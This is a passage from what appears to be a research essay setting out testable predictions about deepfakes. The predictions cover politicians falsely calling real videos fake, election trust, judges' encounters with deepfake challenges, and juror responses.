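As people learn how good generators are, politicians should benefit more from falsely claiming that real videos are fake. In most of the American tests up to 2022, false denials helped politicians only against written stories. If the tests are repeated in 2028 with at least 1,500 people in each group, calling a real video fake should raise support by at least 0.1 standard deviations compared with staying silent. A smaller effect would refute this prediction and suggest that people still find video more convincing than text.

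People's confidence in elections will probably depend much more on whether their candidate wins than on fakes. After the US House elections of November 2028, researchers could repeat the district comparison suggested earlier for the 2026 midterms. Among supporters of losing candidates, the drop in confidence in the local count should be less than five percentage points larger in districts with many fakes than in districts with few. A larger gap would be the best evidence yet that synthetic media damage trust in elections themselves.

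Of the federal judges surveyed, 1.6% had encountered a deepfake challenge in 2024 and 2025. If the Federal Judicial Center repeats its survey for 2026 and 2027, the figure should be between 3% and 10%. Less than 3% would mean the growth of synthetic media was hardly reaching federal disputes. More than 10% would suggest lawyers had begun to call recordings fake routinely, despite the penalties. In a matching survey of state judges, the share should be at least twice as high, because more people in state courts lack lawyers and time is shorter. An equal or lower share would be evidence against the conditions proposed above.

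The prediction about jurors is the least certain because so few experiments have tested them. In a mock trial that rests on one genuine video, an unsupported suggestion that it is a deepfake should lower the share of guilty verdicts by at least ten percentage points. Matching footage from an independent camera should reduce that drop by more than half. If the suggestion had no effect, fears about sceptical jurors would look exaggerated. If it lowered guilty verdicts just as much despite the matching footage, corroboration would protect genuine recordings far less than the Reffitt trial suggests.
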